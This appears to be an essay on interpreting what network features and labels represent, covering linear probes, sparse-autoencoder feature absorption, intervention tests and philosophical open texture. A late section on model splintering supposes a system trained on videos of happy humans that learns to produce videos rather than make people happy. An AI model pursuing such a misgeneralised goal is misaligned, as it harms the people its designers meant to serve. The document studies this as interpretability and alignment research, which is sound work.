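Researchers could also search for tiny pixel changes that switch the label off even though people still see an ordinary robin. Such an image, called an *adversarial image*, would show that the label depends on patterns people don't use to recognise birds, and that neither "bird" nor "typical bird" describes the limits of its detection set. The miss would again be an error whether the label means "bird" or "typical bird".

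### Reading a category out with a linear probe

Information about a category may be spread over many units inside a network. One way to look for it is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. To build one for birds, a researcher would:

1. mark each photograph in a collection "bird" or "not bird";
2. run the photographs through the network and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers;
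3. use most of the photographs to learn a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for birds and low for everything else;
4. test the weights on the remaining photographs.

Training the probe doesn't change the network. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that if the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the property.

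Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this conclusion with mutual information, which here is how much knowing the layer's activity reduces uncertainty about the category. A probe's expected loss measures how badly its stated probabilities fit the true answers, and it can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. Subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives the minimum mutual information. If one thing in five is a bird, the initial uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.52 bits about whether something is a bird.

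A linear probe also tests whether the information is easy to extract. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is merely present from information in a usable format. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple weighted sum could identify the object.

A successful probe doesn't settle the content of the bird label, because the researcher chose the category. Another researcher could mark the penguins "not bird" and train a second probe on the same layer, and it might do just as well. If it did, the layer would carry information about both birds and typical birds. We would still have to find out which of the two, if either, the rest of the network uses.

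### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features in a network's activity without anyone choosing the categories beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active features at a time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

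â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the recorded activity of one layer. The encoder turns it into f, a list of feature strengths, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder then produces â, a reconstruction of a. Each active feature adds its own fixed pattern to â, in proportion to the feature's strength. Training brings â closer to a while penalising large numbers of active features.

An autoencoder usually has many more features than there are activity values to describe. The public autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues examined for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and others for the same model have about a million.

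Each feature has an encoder side, which determines when it fires, and a decoder side, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and the two need not match. Tian and colleagues also point out that these features are learned approximations of the network, not parts of it. A feature may therefore miss something that the network detects.

### Naming a feature from its best examples

An autoencoder's features are identified only by number, so researchers name them as they name single units, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Language models now often write the descriptions, and other language models test each description by using it to predict whether the feature will activate on new text.

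The method is good at finding some false alarms. If nineteen of a feature's twenty strongest examples show birds and one shows a bat, the researcher will see the bat. But this checks precision only for strong activations. The feature may also respond weakly to many things that never appear among its top examples.

Misses are harder to find because they are among the inputs on which the feature does not fire. In the worked example, a sample of 100 such encounters would contain about three birds. The problem is much worse for rare categories. If one text in 10,000 is a harmful request and a feature fires for half of those requests, a researcher would have to read about 20,000 texts on which it does not fire to find one miss.

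Chanin and colleagues note that most interpretability work relied on the strongest examples, and that the more rigorous studies often measured only precision. The few that looked briefly at recall found it worse than expected. Tian and colleagues found a related problem with automatic descriptions. In preliminary tests, the new examples a language model wrote for a feature were less likely to activate it when the model also received the feature's description. After inspecting samples, they suspected that some descriptions were too general. The breadth of a description such as "birds" may come from the person or model that wrote it, so we can't use it as evidence for the full reading.

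### The feature that ignored "short"

Chanin and colleagues measured recall on words that begin with a given letter, a category with clear members. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", recorded the model's activity on the word, and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80 per cent of the words. They then compared each probe with the autoencoder feature most similar to it.

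None of the autoencoders matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders that allowed few active features at once, and the reverse in those that allowed many.

Feature 6510 looked like a detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. (The bird label would score 0.89.) But it didn't fire for "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. It matched the probe's "starts with S" pattern only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510 did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that pattern.

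To test whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component. They call this *feature absorption* because the specific feature does part of what the general feature would otherwise do.

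They reproduced absorption in a small artificial system with four known features. One feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and another in 5 per cent. When all the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the rarer feature appeared only together with the common one, the autoencoder's feature for the common one stopped firing on inputs that contained both. This reduced the average number of the two features active per input from 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, with an equally good reconstruction. The precision of the autoencoder's feature for the common one remained 1, but its recall fell to 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

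Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or with fewer features active at once. They probably undercounted it, because they counted a case only when the main feature was completely inactive and one substitute feature had a much larger effect than any other.

The main feature for words that start with S misses "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. "Short" is not an atypical S word in the way that a penguin is an atypical bird. A bird feature could also miss penguins because they had a separate feature, but it could just as easily miss robins if the autoencoder had a robin feature, and still fire for obscure birds that had no features of their own. It would then be wrong to describe the bird feature as representing "typical bird".

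The inputs that trigger feature 6510 also suggest that it denotes words that start with S, except "short" and perhaps some others, while what it adds suggests that it denotes all words that start with S. On the second reading, the feature is wrong when it doesn't activate on "short", but this doesn't show that the language model was mistaken about the word. Before we treat an inactive feature as a network's error, we have to check whether another feature has taken its place.

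### Later measurements and attempted repairs

The original measure of absorption worked only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has moved the information about the first letter to another position in the text. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a different measure. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this measure calculates how much each feature contributes to the probe's pattern instead of setting features to zero, which makes it more consistent across layers.

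*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates SAEBench's absorption score with ten words that start with S. The main feature fires for seven of them and other features cover the remaining three, so the main feature's recall is 70 per cent and the absorption score is 30 per cent. If nothing else had covered those three words, recall would still be 70 per cent, but the information that they start with S might be missing. For the bird label, we would similarly need to check whether anything else in the network responds to the 27 missed birds as birds.

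The reverse can also happen, with a general feature replacing several specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this case, in which an autoencoder represents apples, bananas and pears by one shared fruit feature. It calculates that the cheapest representation changes at a sparsity penalty of

λ_c = α² k/(k − 1)

where k is the number of specific features active at once and α measures how far each differs from what they share. One can see where the formula comes from by comparing costs. Using one shared feature saves k − 1 penalties but loses k differences, each costing α², so the shared feature is cheaper when the penalty λ is greater than λ_c. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two specific features and 0.375 for three. A feature that someone has named "robin" from its best examples might therefore respond to birds in general, which would appear as false alarms for "robin".

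*Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder by arranging features as parents and children, with a gate that keeps a child's activity within its parent's. If "penguin" is under "bird", the penguin feature can't fire unless the bird feature does. But the gate can also prevent the mismatch by keeping the penguin feature silent. Measured absorption might then fall while the autoencoder still misses the penguin, so researchers would need to measure recall as well.

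Recall is easier to measure on artificial data, because the designers know which features are present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies, and scores each autoencoder feature's precision and recall as a detector of the known feature it matches best. Such a test can show which autoencoders tend to miss cases where a known feature is present. It does not address the question of content, because the designers have decided what each feature should stand for.

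### Feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues wanted to measure misses without relying on a description that might be too broad. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

They took 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that occurred often enough and still fired on shortened passages. Most of these had high sensitivity, but 82 of the easily interpretable ones responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth.

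To check whether the scores were low because the language model wrote poor imitations, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failures "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the feature. These features therefore seem to miss inputs that people would group with the ones they detect.

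Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. The same trend appeared across seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features and were meant to reduce the problems of large autoencoders.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for the penguin question, because the new passages resemble ones that already activated the feature and so are typical of what it detects. If engineers tested the bird label this way, they would start from robins and sparrows, generate more robins and sparrows, and get a sensitivity of about 0.95, even if the label missed every penguin and ostrich. High sensitivity is therefore compatible with both readings, but low sensitivity counts against even the narrow one, because it means the feature misses things very similar to those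 it detects.

These results also come from small language models. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and Tian and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and the even smaller Pythia-160M. The pressure to use few features at once exists whatever the model's size, so features from today's largest systems could well have similar gaps. But we can't infer from these figures how common those gaps are.

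### Changing one thing about a bird

Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoder features of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on photographs of birds. They used a public collection in which people have recorded up to 312 attributes of each bird, such as wing colour or breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for a matching feature, or a group of up to three features that together matched it better.

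Groups of features did better than single features in every type of autoencoder tested on CLIP, but linear probes did much better than either. Some information about the birds' attributes was therefore present in the model's activity without appearing as a separate feature. The results also mean that an inactive feature may belong to a group whose other features are active. If all the features in the group raise the "bird" score, the network itself uses them as a group, but if only the researcher has combined them, the group is little evidence of what the network represents.

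A feature might match an attribute only because the two tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change only one attribute, such as by adding spots to a plain breast. The features they had matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score adds the two effects. If "spotted" features were active in 10 of 100 photographs before the edit and 70 after it, while "solid" features fell from 80 to 30, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

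Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero. In one design, larger autoencoders matched people's records better but responded much less reliably to the edits. A good statistical match therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature follows the attribute itself.

They also removed whole objects from more crowded scenes. This kind of edit could show whether the bird label responds to the bird or the branch, but it can't be used to study a penguin that never activated the label, because removing the penguin can't deactivate a label that is already inactive. To investigate misses, engineers would have to add atypical birds to scenes or gradually change a detected bird into one that doesn't activate the label.

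### Changing the label itself

Researchers can also change the activity inside the network without changing the input, as Chanin and colleagues did when they set feature 1085 to zero. They can strengthen a feature, weaken it or replace its value with one from another input. If the output changes in the expected way, they have evidence that the network uses the feature. A probe can't provide this evidence because it can read information that the network doesn't use.

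Switching a label on artificially shows what effects it has, but not which things it applies to. Suppose engineers switch on the bird label while the network processes a photograph of a penguin, and the "bird" score rises. This shows that the label contributes to the score, but not that it should have fired for the penguin. Switching it on for a truck would probably raise the score too, and nobody would conclude that the label applies to trucks.

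In a larger system, the consequences can still be informative because they show which conclusions the system draws from the label. But the only consequence in a simple classifier is the score, which should rise on either reading.

### Harding's criteria

Harding combines probes and interventions in a test of whether a pattern of activity represents a property. She proposes three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
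- Use: the system uses this information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of a particular input.

A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. To test whether the system uses the information, a researcher changes the activity so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the system uses the information, it should then do worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a language model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, this supports the claim that the model used that information. A switch to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" doesn't support the claim,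 because the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activity so that the probes' output is correct, again leaving other properties alone. Harding imagines the language model BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If BERT did so because it treated "waltzes" as a verb, changing the relevant activity until the probes read "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

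We could run the same test when a network fails to classify a penguin as a bird, by changing the network's activity until the probes' output is "bird". If the network then does better at its task, the original activity misrepresented the penguin. This result depends on how we score the task. The change improves the score if the correct answer for a penguin is "bird", in which case the miss was an error, but it lowers the score if the task is to find typical birds. The same problem arises with how the penguin is labelled in the probe's training set.

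Harding openly stipulates the task to avoid the dispute about whether a model's states have meaning independently of people's interpretation. Her criteria can therefore show that a state represents birds relative to a task, but we need something else, such as the training record or the system's goals, to justify choosing that task over another.

She also recognises that two properties may be so closely connected that no intervention changes one without the other. In that case, it may be indeterminate which of them a pattern represents. This could happen with "bird" and "looks like a typical bird" if the network stores no separate information about them.

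*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of the proposal. It argues that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general, and that misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion because it explains nothing on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. Even if misrepresentation isn't needed to show that a state is a representation, we need the concept here because we want to know whether a missed penguin is an error.

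### A test protocol for the bird label

Engineers who want to know how to read a bird label could combine these methods. They should fix the level of activity that counts as firing before they start, because a lower threshold will usually raise recall and produce more false alarms. They would then:

1. show the network at least 200 typical birds, including some in unusual settings and poses;
2. show it at least 200 atypical birds of several kinds, such as penguins, ostriches and kiwis, in the same range of settings;
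3. show it bats and toy birds, seals and other animals that resemble the atypical birds or live beside them, and the same settings without any animals;
4. for each missed bird, check whether a probe can identify it as a bird and whether another feature raises the "bird" score in the label's place;
5. switch the label off for birds it detected and on for birds it missed, and record what the rest of the system does;
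6. correct the system about penguins, and then test it on other atypical birds and check whether it revises its earlier reports.

Testing more atypical birds gives a more precise estimate of how often the label fires for them. In the worked example, the label fired for 2 of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 32 per cent. If it had fired for 20 of 200, the range would be about 6 to 15 per cent.

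| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The label fires for atypical birds nearly as often as for typical ones, and rarely for lookalikes | Full |
| It fires for typical birds in every setting, but no more often for atypical birds than for lookalikes | Narrow, if statistics determine content |
| Its response depends on the setting and not on the bird | Neither, because it detects something that accompanies birds |
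| It misses penguins, but another feature raises the "bird" score for them | Neither for the label alone, since the network still treats penguins as birds |
| A probe identifies missed penguins as birds, but nothing else in the network uses this information | Neither |
| Switching the label on or off changes only the "bird" score | Neither, because both readings predict it |
| Switching it on for missed penguins helps the system reach a goal that concerns all birds | Full, relative to that goal |
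| After correction, the system withdraws its earlier reports that there were no birds | Full |
| After correction, the system reports new penguins but stands by its old reports | Narrow, though it may simply not have reviewed them |

If the results conflict, engineers can't resolve the conflict by counting rows. For example, a label could have the second result on the list and still support the full reading on a teleosemantic theory if its training set contained penguins marked "bird". Engineers should consult the training record as separate evidence whenever they can.

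Correction is hardest to interpret in a fixed classifier, which has no earlier reports to withdraw and can change only if engineers retrain it. They can still learn something from how far the correction spreads. If retraining the network on a few penguins also leads it to recognise ostriches and kiwis, it probably already had information that grouped these birds together, and retraining linked the label to that information. If they have to correct it separately for each kind of bird, there was probably no such grouping. They should also retest it on the seals, because a network that now labels seals as birds may only have learned to respond to dark, upright shapes.

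## Categories with no settled boundary

The full reading assumes that the label has a full category to denote. That was safe for birds, since zoologists agree that penguins are birds. But for some categories, people agree about the typical members and have never settled the rest. If a label doesn't fire for one of the unsettled cases, there may be no full category that makes this a miss.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

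In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. Jackman (1999) adapts the story in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On the island, all birds fly and nothing else does, and the islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. About half of their beliefs about aves fit the translation "bird", and the other half fit "flying thing".

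An islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands, he discovers that it isn't alive and concludes that not all aves are living things. He thinks that he always meant "flying thing" and that one of his old beliefs was false. If he had first seen the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave. When it took off, he would have concluded that aves aren't the only things that fly, and he would have thought that he always meant "bird".

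Edwin's use of "ave" up to that day is the same in both stories, so it can't determine whether the word covers aeroplanes. Efficiency and mutual information can't either, because on the island birds and flying things are the same creatures. This resembles the training set without penguins, where "bird" and "typical bird" tied. We could break that tie by asking what the annotators would have said about a penguin, but what the islanders would say about an aeroplane depends on how we introduce it to them. The recognition version of indicator semantics therefore gives two answers.

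Edwin might not behave like this. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, which criticises Jackman's conclusions, finds it more natural for Edwin to stop calling the aeroplane an "ave" once he has seen it close up. If he would do so however he came across it, his dispositions favoured "bird" all along. But Jackman's argument needs only one word for which the order of events matters, and he has a more realistic example. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking type in present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one gradually fades into the other, and that both belong to one species. If they had explored the Zambezi before they reached Zimbabwe, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species.

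Unlike Edwin, a classifier with fixed weights processes each photograph separately, so a photograph of an aeroplane in flight can't affect its response to one of a parked aeroplane. It might fire for the first and not for the second every time, and nothing inside it would have to resolve the conflict. Edwin settles on a meaning because he notices the conflict and gives up a belief. A network that keeps learning is a little more like him, since earlier examples can affect how it classifies later ones.

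### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is a cat with extraordinary powers or a member of a new species.

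Simon Blackburn gives a less fanciful example, which Shapiro and Roberts also quote. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medical technology made it possible for these to be two different women, and the old use of "mother" doesn't determine which of them is the real mother.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can remove the vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture in this way because we don't know which questions will come up. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The difference matters for a classifier because there is still a right answer when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, but not when the category itself is open.

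Many philosophers think words for natural kinds have settled boundaries, because a new case either is or isn't the same kind of thing as the samples. Waismann would have disagreed, since one of his examples of an unsettled boundary was gold. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts don't take sides on whether nature has ready-made divisions, but they point out that the right classification depends on its purpose, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if "bird" has a settled boundary, it is hard to believe that "toy", "harmful request" or "happy" does.

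When a category has no settled boundary, precision and recall have no single value. Suppose the bird network is given its usual 1,000 inputs and 50 pictures of small feathered dinosaurs, and nobody has decided whether these dinosaurs count as birds. The label fires for 30 of them.

| Decision about the 50 pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| They show birds | 203/220 = 0.92 | 203/250 = 0.81 |
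| They don't show birds | 173/220 = 0.79 | 173/200 = 0.865 |

More careful measurement won't settle which row is right. An engineer who reports only one row has decided how to use the word "bird", perhaps without noticing.

### Letting later use decide

Jackman thinks that how people use a word later can help determine what it meant before. He calls this view temporal externalism. Most philosophers accept that past speakers and other members of a community help fix what someone's words mean, as with "Peano" and "arthritis". Jackman argues that including past use but excluding future use would be arbitrary, because today's use will be past use tomorrow.

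The zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe don't. On Jackman's view, someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, given how naturalists went on to use the name. If the naturalists had explored in the other order, the same statement would have been false. He denies that this requires causes to work backwards. When John's number comes up five days after he buys a lottery ticket, we can say that he bought the winning ticket, although the draw didn't change the ticket.

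Jackman also counts a later use only if it resolves the old conflicts while keeping enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs, and if no alternative keeps significantly more of them. For example, English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes. The narrower modern use changed the word's meaning, so the earlier speakers weren't wrong to call a boy a girl. A word's meaning stays indeterminate if a community splits and its two halves settle the word differently, or if people stop using the word before the question comes up.

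Wilson didn't draw this conclusion from his own example. He held that the evidence for a word's extension should come only from what we can reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* adds that Edwin couldn't keep revising his beliefs about aves, and still think he had understood the word all along, unless he was guided by a more stable belief that left room for events nobody can foresee. I don't think this second objection should worry temporal externalists much, because a person can be disposed to laugh at jokes that nobody has written yet without having any belief about them. Wilson's restriction is harder to dismiss, since a speaker can't act on a use that doesn't exist yet.

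Hartry Field's theory of *partial reference* satisfies the restriction. Before the aeroplane arrives, "ave" partially denotes birds and partially denotes flying things, and a sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations. "Some aves are tasty" is therefore true, while "All aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false, because it holds for birds but not for everything that flies. Jackman objects that the word's meaning then changes when Edwin meets the aeroplane, although neither Edwin nor his neighbours think so. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman also considers denying that use ultimately gives words their meaning, but he thinks it more promising to count future use as part of what gives them their meaning.

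Splits in usage are unusual in human communities, but engineers routinely copy a network's weights and train the copies on different data. Suppose they train one copy to apply its label to aeroplanes and another not to. Both copies' labels descend from the original label, and each change fits the original training equally well. By Jackman's rule, the original label was indeterminate between "bird" and "flying thing", which Field's theory also implies. Temporal externalism therefore helps least with the systems that people copy and retrain most.

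### Videos of happy humans

AI safety researchers use the term *model splintering* for a similar problem in machines. Features that occurred together in a system's training no longer do so in new conditions, and the system's categories no longer fit what it encounters. The aeroplane separates two features of "ave" in this way, because it flies but is not alive. The consequences may be more serious if the system acts on its label, because it will keep pursuing one of the separated features and may ignore the others.

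Suppose engineers train a system on videos of happy humans, intending it to learn what to bring about. Two goals fit the training equally well:

- R₁: more happy humans
- R₂: more videos of happy humans

Every training video shows a happy human, so the training data fit both the goal of making humans happy and the goal of producing videos of happy humans. These goals lead to different actions when the system can generate such videos without any humans, or make people happy while nobody is filming. This is another case of the problem of depth, with the video as the intermediate step between the person and the label. A system that learned R₂ could distinguish people from videos perfectly well and still produce videos, since its label would be correct for them.

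In practice, training would leave far more than two candidate goals. If it leaves ten yes-or-no questions open, such as whether the person must be alive, whether the smile must be sincere and whether the person must be outdoors, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. If the system is equally likely to learn any of them, the chance that it learns the right one is less than 0.1 per cent.

A critic may answer that the system needn't learn exactly the right goal, because a system that aims at happy people outdoors will still make people happy. Suppose eight of the ten questions are harmless like this. Then 2⁸, or 256, of the 1,024 candidates are good enough, and the chance of learning one of them is one in four. Each further harmless question doubles both numbers and leaves the chance unchanged, but each further question that matters halves it. Harmless questions still add combinations of features,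 so the same videos leave more of them untested.

These figures assume that all candidates are equally likely, which is surely wrong because training favours some goals over others. But nobody can be sure that it favours the ones we want.

One proposal is to build in a preference for goals that concern hidden causes. The system would treat a smile as evidence of happiness, much as people treat flight as evidence that something is a bird. It would need a model of how feelings affect faces and how faces appear in videos, and its engineers would attach the reward to the feelings in this model rather than to the pixels. This looks like an improvement, but the engineers would have to favour the goal about feelings deliberately, based on what they want. The training videos don't supply that preference, because a hypothesis about video files alone already explains everything the system has seen.

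### True or commonly believed

A label for truth can have the same ambiguity. Suppose researchers want to detect when a language model's activity represents a sentence as true. They could train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activity that true and false sentences produce. But people have to label those sentences "true" or "false", and they can do so only according to what they believe. If the researchers choose uncontroversial facts, such as the locations of capital cities, every true sentence is also commonly believed, and its words may tend to occur together in ordinary text.

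| Sentence | True | Commonly believed | Names things that often occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Peru | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4,817 × 263 = 1,266,871 | Yes | No | No |

A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" could score perfectly by tracking truth, common belief, or which words tend to occur together. Negated sentences would expose a probe that relied on words occurring together. They wouldn't separate truth from common belief, because people who believe that Paris is in France also disbelieve the negation. To separate those two, researchers need sentences that state popular misconceptions and truths that hardly anyone has considered.

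Unlike in Edwin's case, the category itself is settled here, because the multiplication is true whether or not anyone has worked it out. It is still unclear which category the probe detects. If it marks the sentence about the Great Wall "true", it may be a truth detector that has made an error, or a detector of common belief that is working correctly under the wrong name. The difference matters most to someone who wants to catch a model repeating a popular falsehood, because a detector of common belief would mark that falsehood "true".

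A probe might instead detect what the model itself treats as true when it works out an answer. This could differ from both the truth and common belief, for instance if the model had learned a falsehood from a source that few people read. Testing for this would require intervening on the model's activity as well as probing it.

### A label for happiness and a happy mind

Happiness raises the further question of whether a system contains the feeling itself or only a label for it. Some writers have imagined filling the universe with *hedonium*, a hypothetical material that produces as much happiness as possible per unit of matter. A crude version would be a program that keeps increasing a counter called "My_happiness" and repeatedly outputs the statement that it has ultimate happiness.

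One argument against this design starts from the counter's name. If English speakers exchanged the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would contain the greatest possible misery, although nothing in it had changed. The program's symbol for happiness must therefore have some suitable relation to real things before we can call the program happy. The argument suggests three signs of such a relation:

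1. The system uses its symbols to make reasonably accurate predictions.
2. The symbols have so many connections with one another that only one sensible interpretation fits them all.
3. The symbols work as they should in ways that the designers didn't build in directly.

An expectation, for example, should be able to turn out wrong and change as a result. If a machine replays one happy moment a trillion times, whatever the simulated mind expects either comes true every time or never does, so on this argument the replay no longer contains an expectation. A simulated mind that met all three conditions would have to remember, explore and learn, which would make it more like a person with a life than a compact unit of pleasure.

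Suppose particles come together by chance and pass through the exact states that Napoleon's brain passed through during the battle of Waterloo. There is no battle around them, and they soon drift apart. According to the argument, this brain's symbols correspond to nothing and its thoughts have no meaning. One reply is that the brain draws the same conclusions from its apparent experience as Napoleon did from his, just as a mathematician can reason soundly about a perfect circle, though none exists. A defender of the argument can answer that mathematicians choose such ideas because they are useful for reasoning about real circles, and that nobody chose this brain's symbols.

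This reply, like the Swampman case, concerns what the brain is thinking about. Critics of the argument ask instead whether the brain feels anything. If Napoleon was afraid at some point in the battle, it isn't obvious that his duplicate feels no fear merely because no enemy is nearby. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed conditions for conscious experience, which include that information is available throughout the system and that it appears as part of a present situation. Neither of these conditions requires the system's symbols to match its surroundings.

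Critics also point to people kept in constant pleasure by a machine that stimulates their brains. These people would presumably feel the pleasure even if they did almost nothing else. The defender replies that someone who never uses a memory or has any other experience hardly has a human mind any more. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the pleasure is absent. Another objection is that we could reproduce happiness without understanding it, by copying every detail of a happy person that might matter.

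The argument succeeds against the program with the counter, because the designers' name for a variable isn't evidence of happiness, just as their name for an output isn't evidence that the output means "bird". But the argument doesn't establish that a feeling requires a symbol with the right content. A baby can presumably be happy without any symbol for happiness, and a camera system might detect happy faces with perfect precision and recall yet feel nothing. Even a label for the system's own happiness could be active when the system isn't happy. Research into what a label denotes can therefore show whether a system represents happiness, but not whether the system is happy.

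The same distinction applies to suffering. A program that predicts a patient's condition might output "she is in severe pain" without anything in the program being in pain. If it made the prediction by simulating her brain in detail, pain in the program would be harder to rule out, whatever words it used for the result.

### Three ways to handle the open cases

One response is to leave the content indeterminate. We would treat "ave" as Field does, give precision and recall for both interpretations, and decline to call the label's response to an aeroplane right or wrong. This is often the most accurate description of how a label has been used, but it doesn't settle what a system should do next. A drone instructed to keep away from aves still has to choose a route when an aeroplane appears.

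We could instead let people decide each new case. Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways a community can do this. It can extend the word to the new cases, exclude them, give the word two senses, let its application depend on context, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". This gives the decision to the people who will have to live with it, but their answer may depend on how the case happens to be presented, as Edwin's did. Engineers who ask people whether a label should cover a new case should therefore present it to different groups in different ways. If the groups disagree, the label's meaning had left the question open. Different purposes can also justify different answers. Jackman notes that doctors and lawyers apply "narcotic" to slightly different substances, and that neither profession has to be confused.

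The third response is to keep several candidate contents in play. Suppose the system trained on happy humans has 90 units of resources, a video costs 1 unit and making a person happy costs 9. If it simply adds up videos and happy people, it will make 90 videos and help nobody, because videos are cheaper. But its designers could give each goal a diminishing return, so that each further success adds less than the one before. With v videos and h happy people, they might set the total value at

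V = log v + log h

The system then does best by splitting its resources equally between the two goals. It makes 45 videos and makes 5 people happy. If R₁ was the right goal, it wastes half its resources, but that is much better than wasting all of them.

This works only if the right goal is among the candidates. If the system must pursue k goals separately, the same rule gives each 1/k of the resources, so 1,024 candidates would leave the right one with less than a tenth of a unit. Some candidates also conflict, and then no division of resources can satisfy both. For example, a drone can't both keep away from an aeroplane and fly beside it. It might choose the safer action and ask a person what to do next time, which combines this response with the previous one.

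The system must detect when its candidates conflict in order to request clarification at the right moment. An image classifier with a single "ave" score can't do this. It would give an aeroplane a high or low score, as it does with everything else, and nobody would know that a new question had come up.
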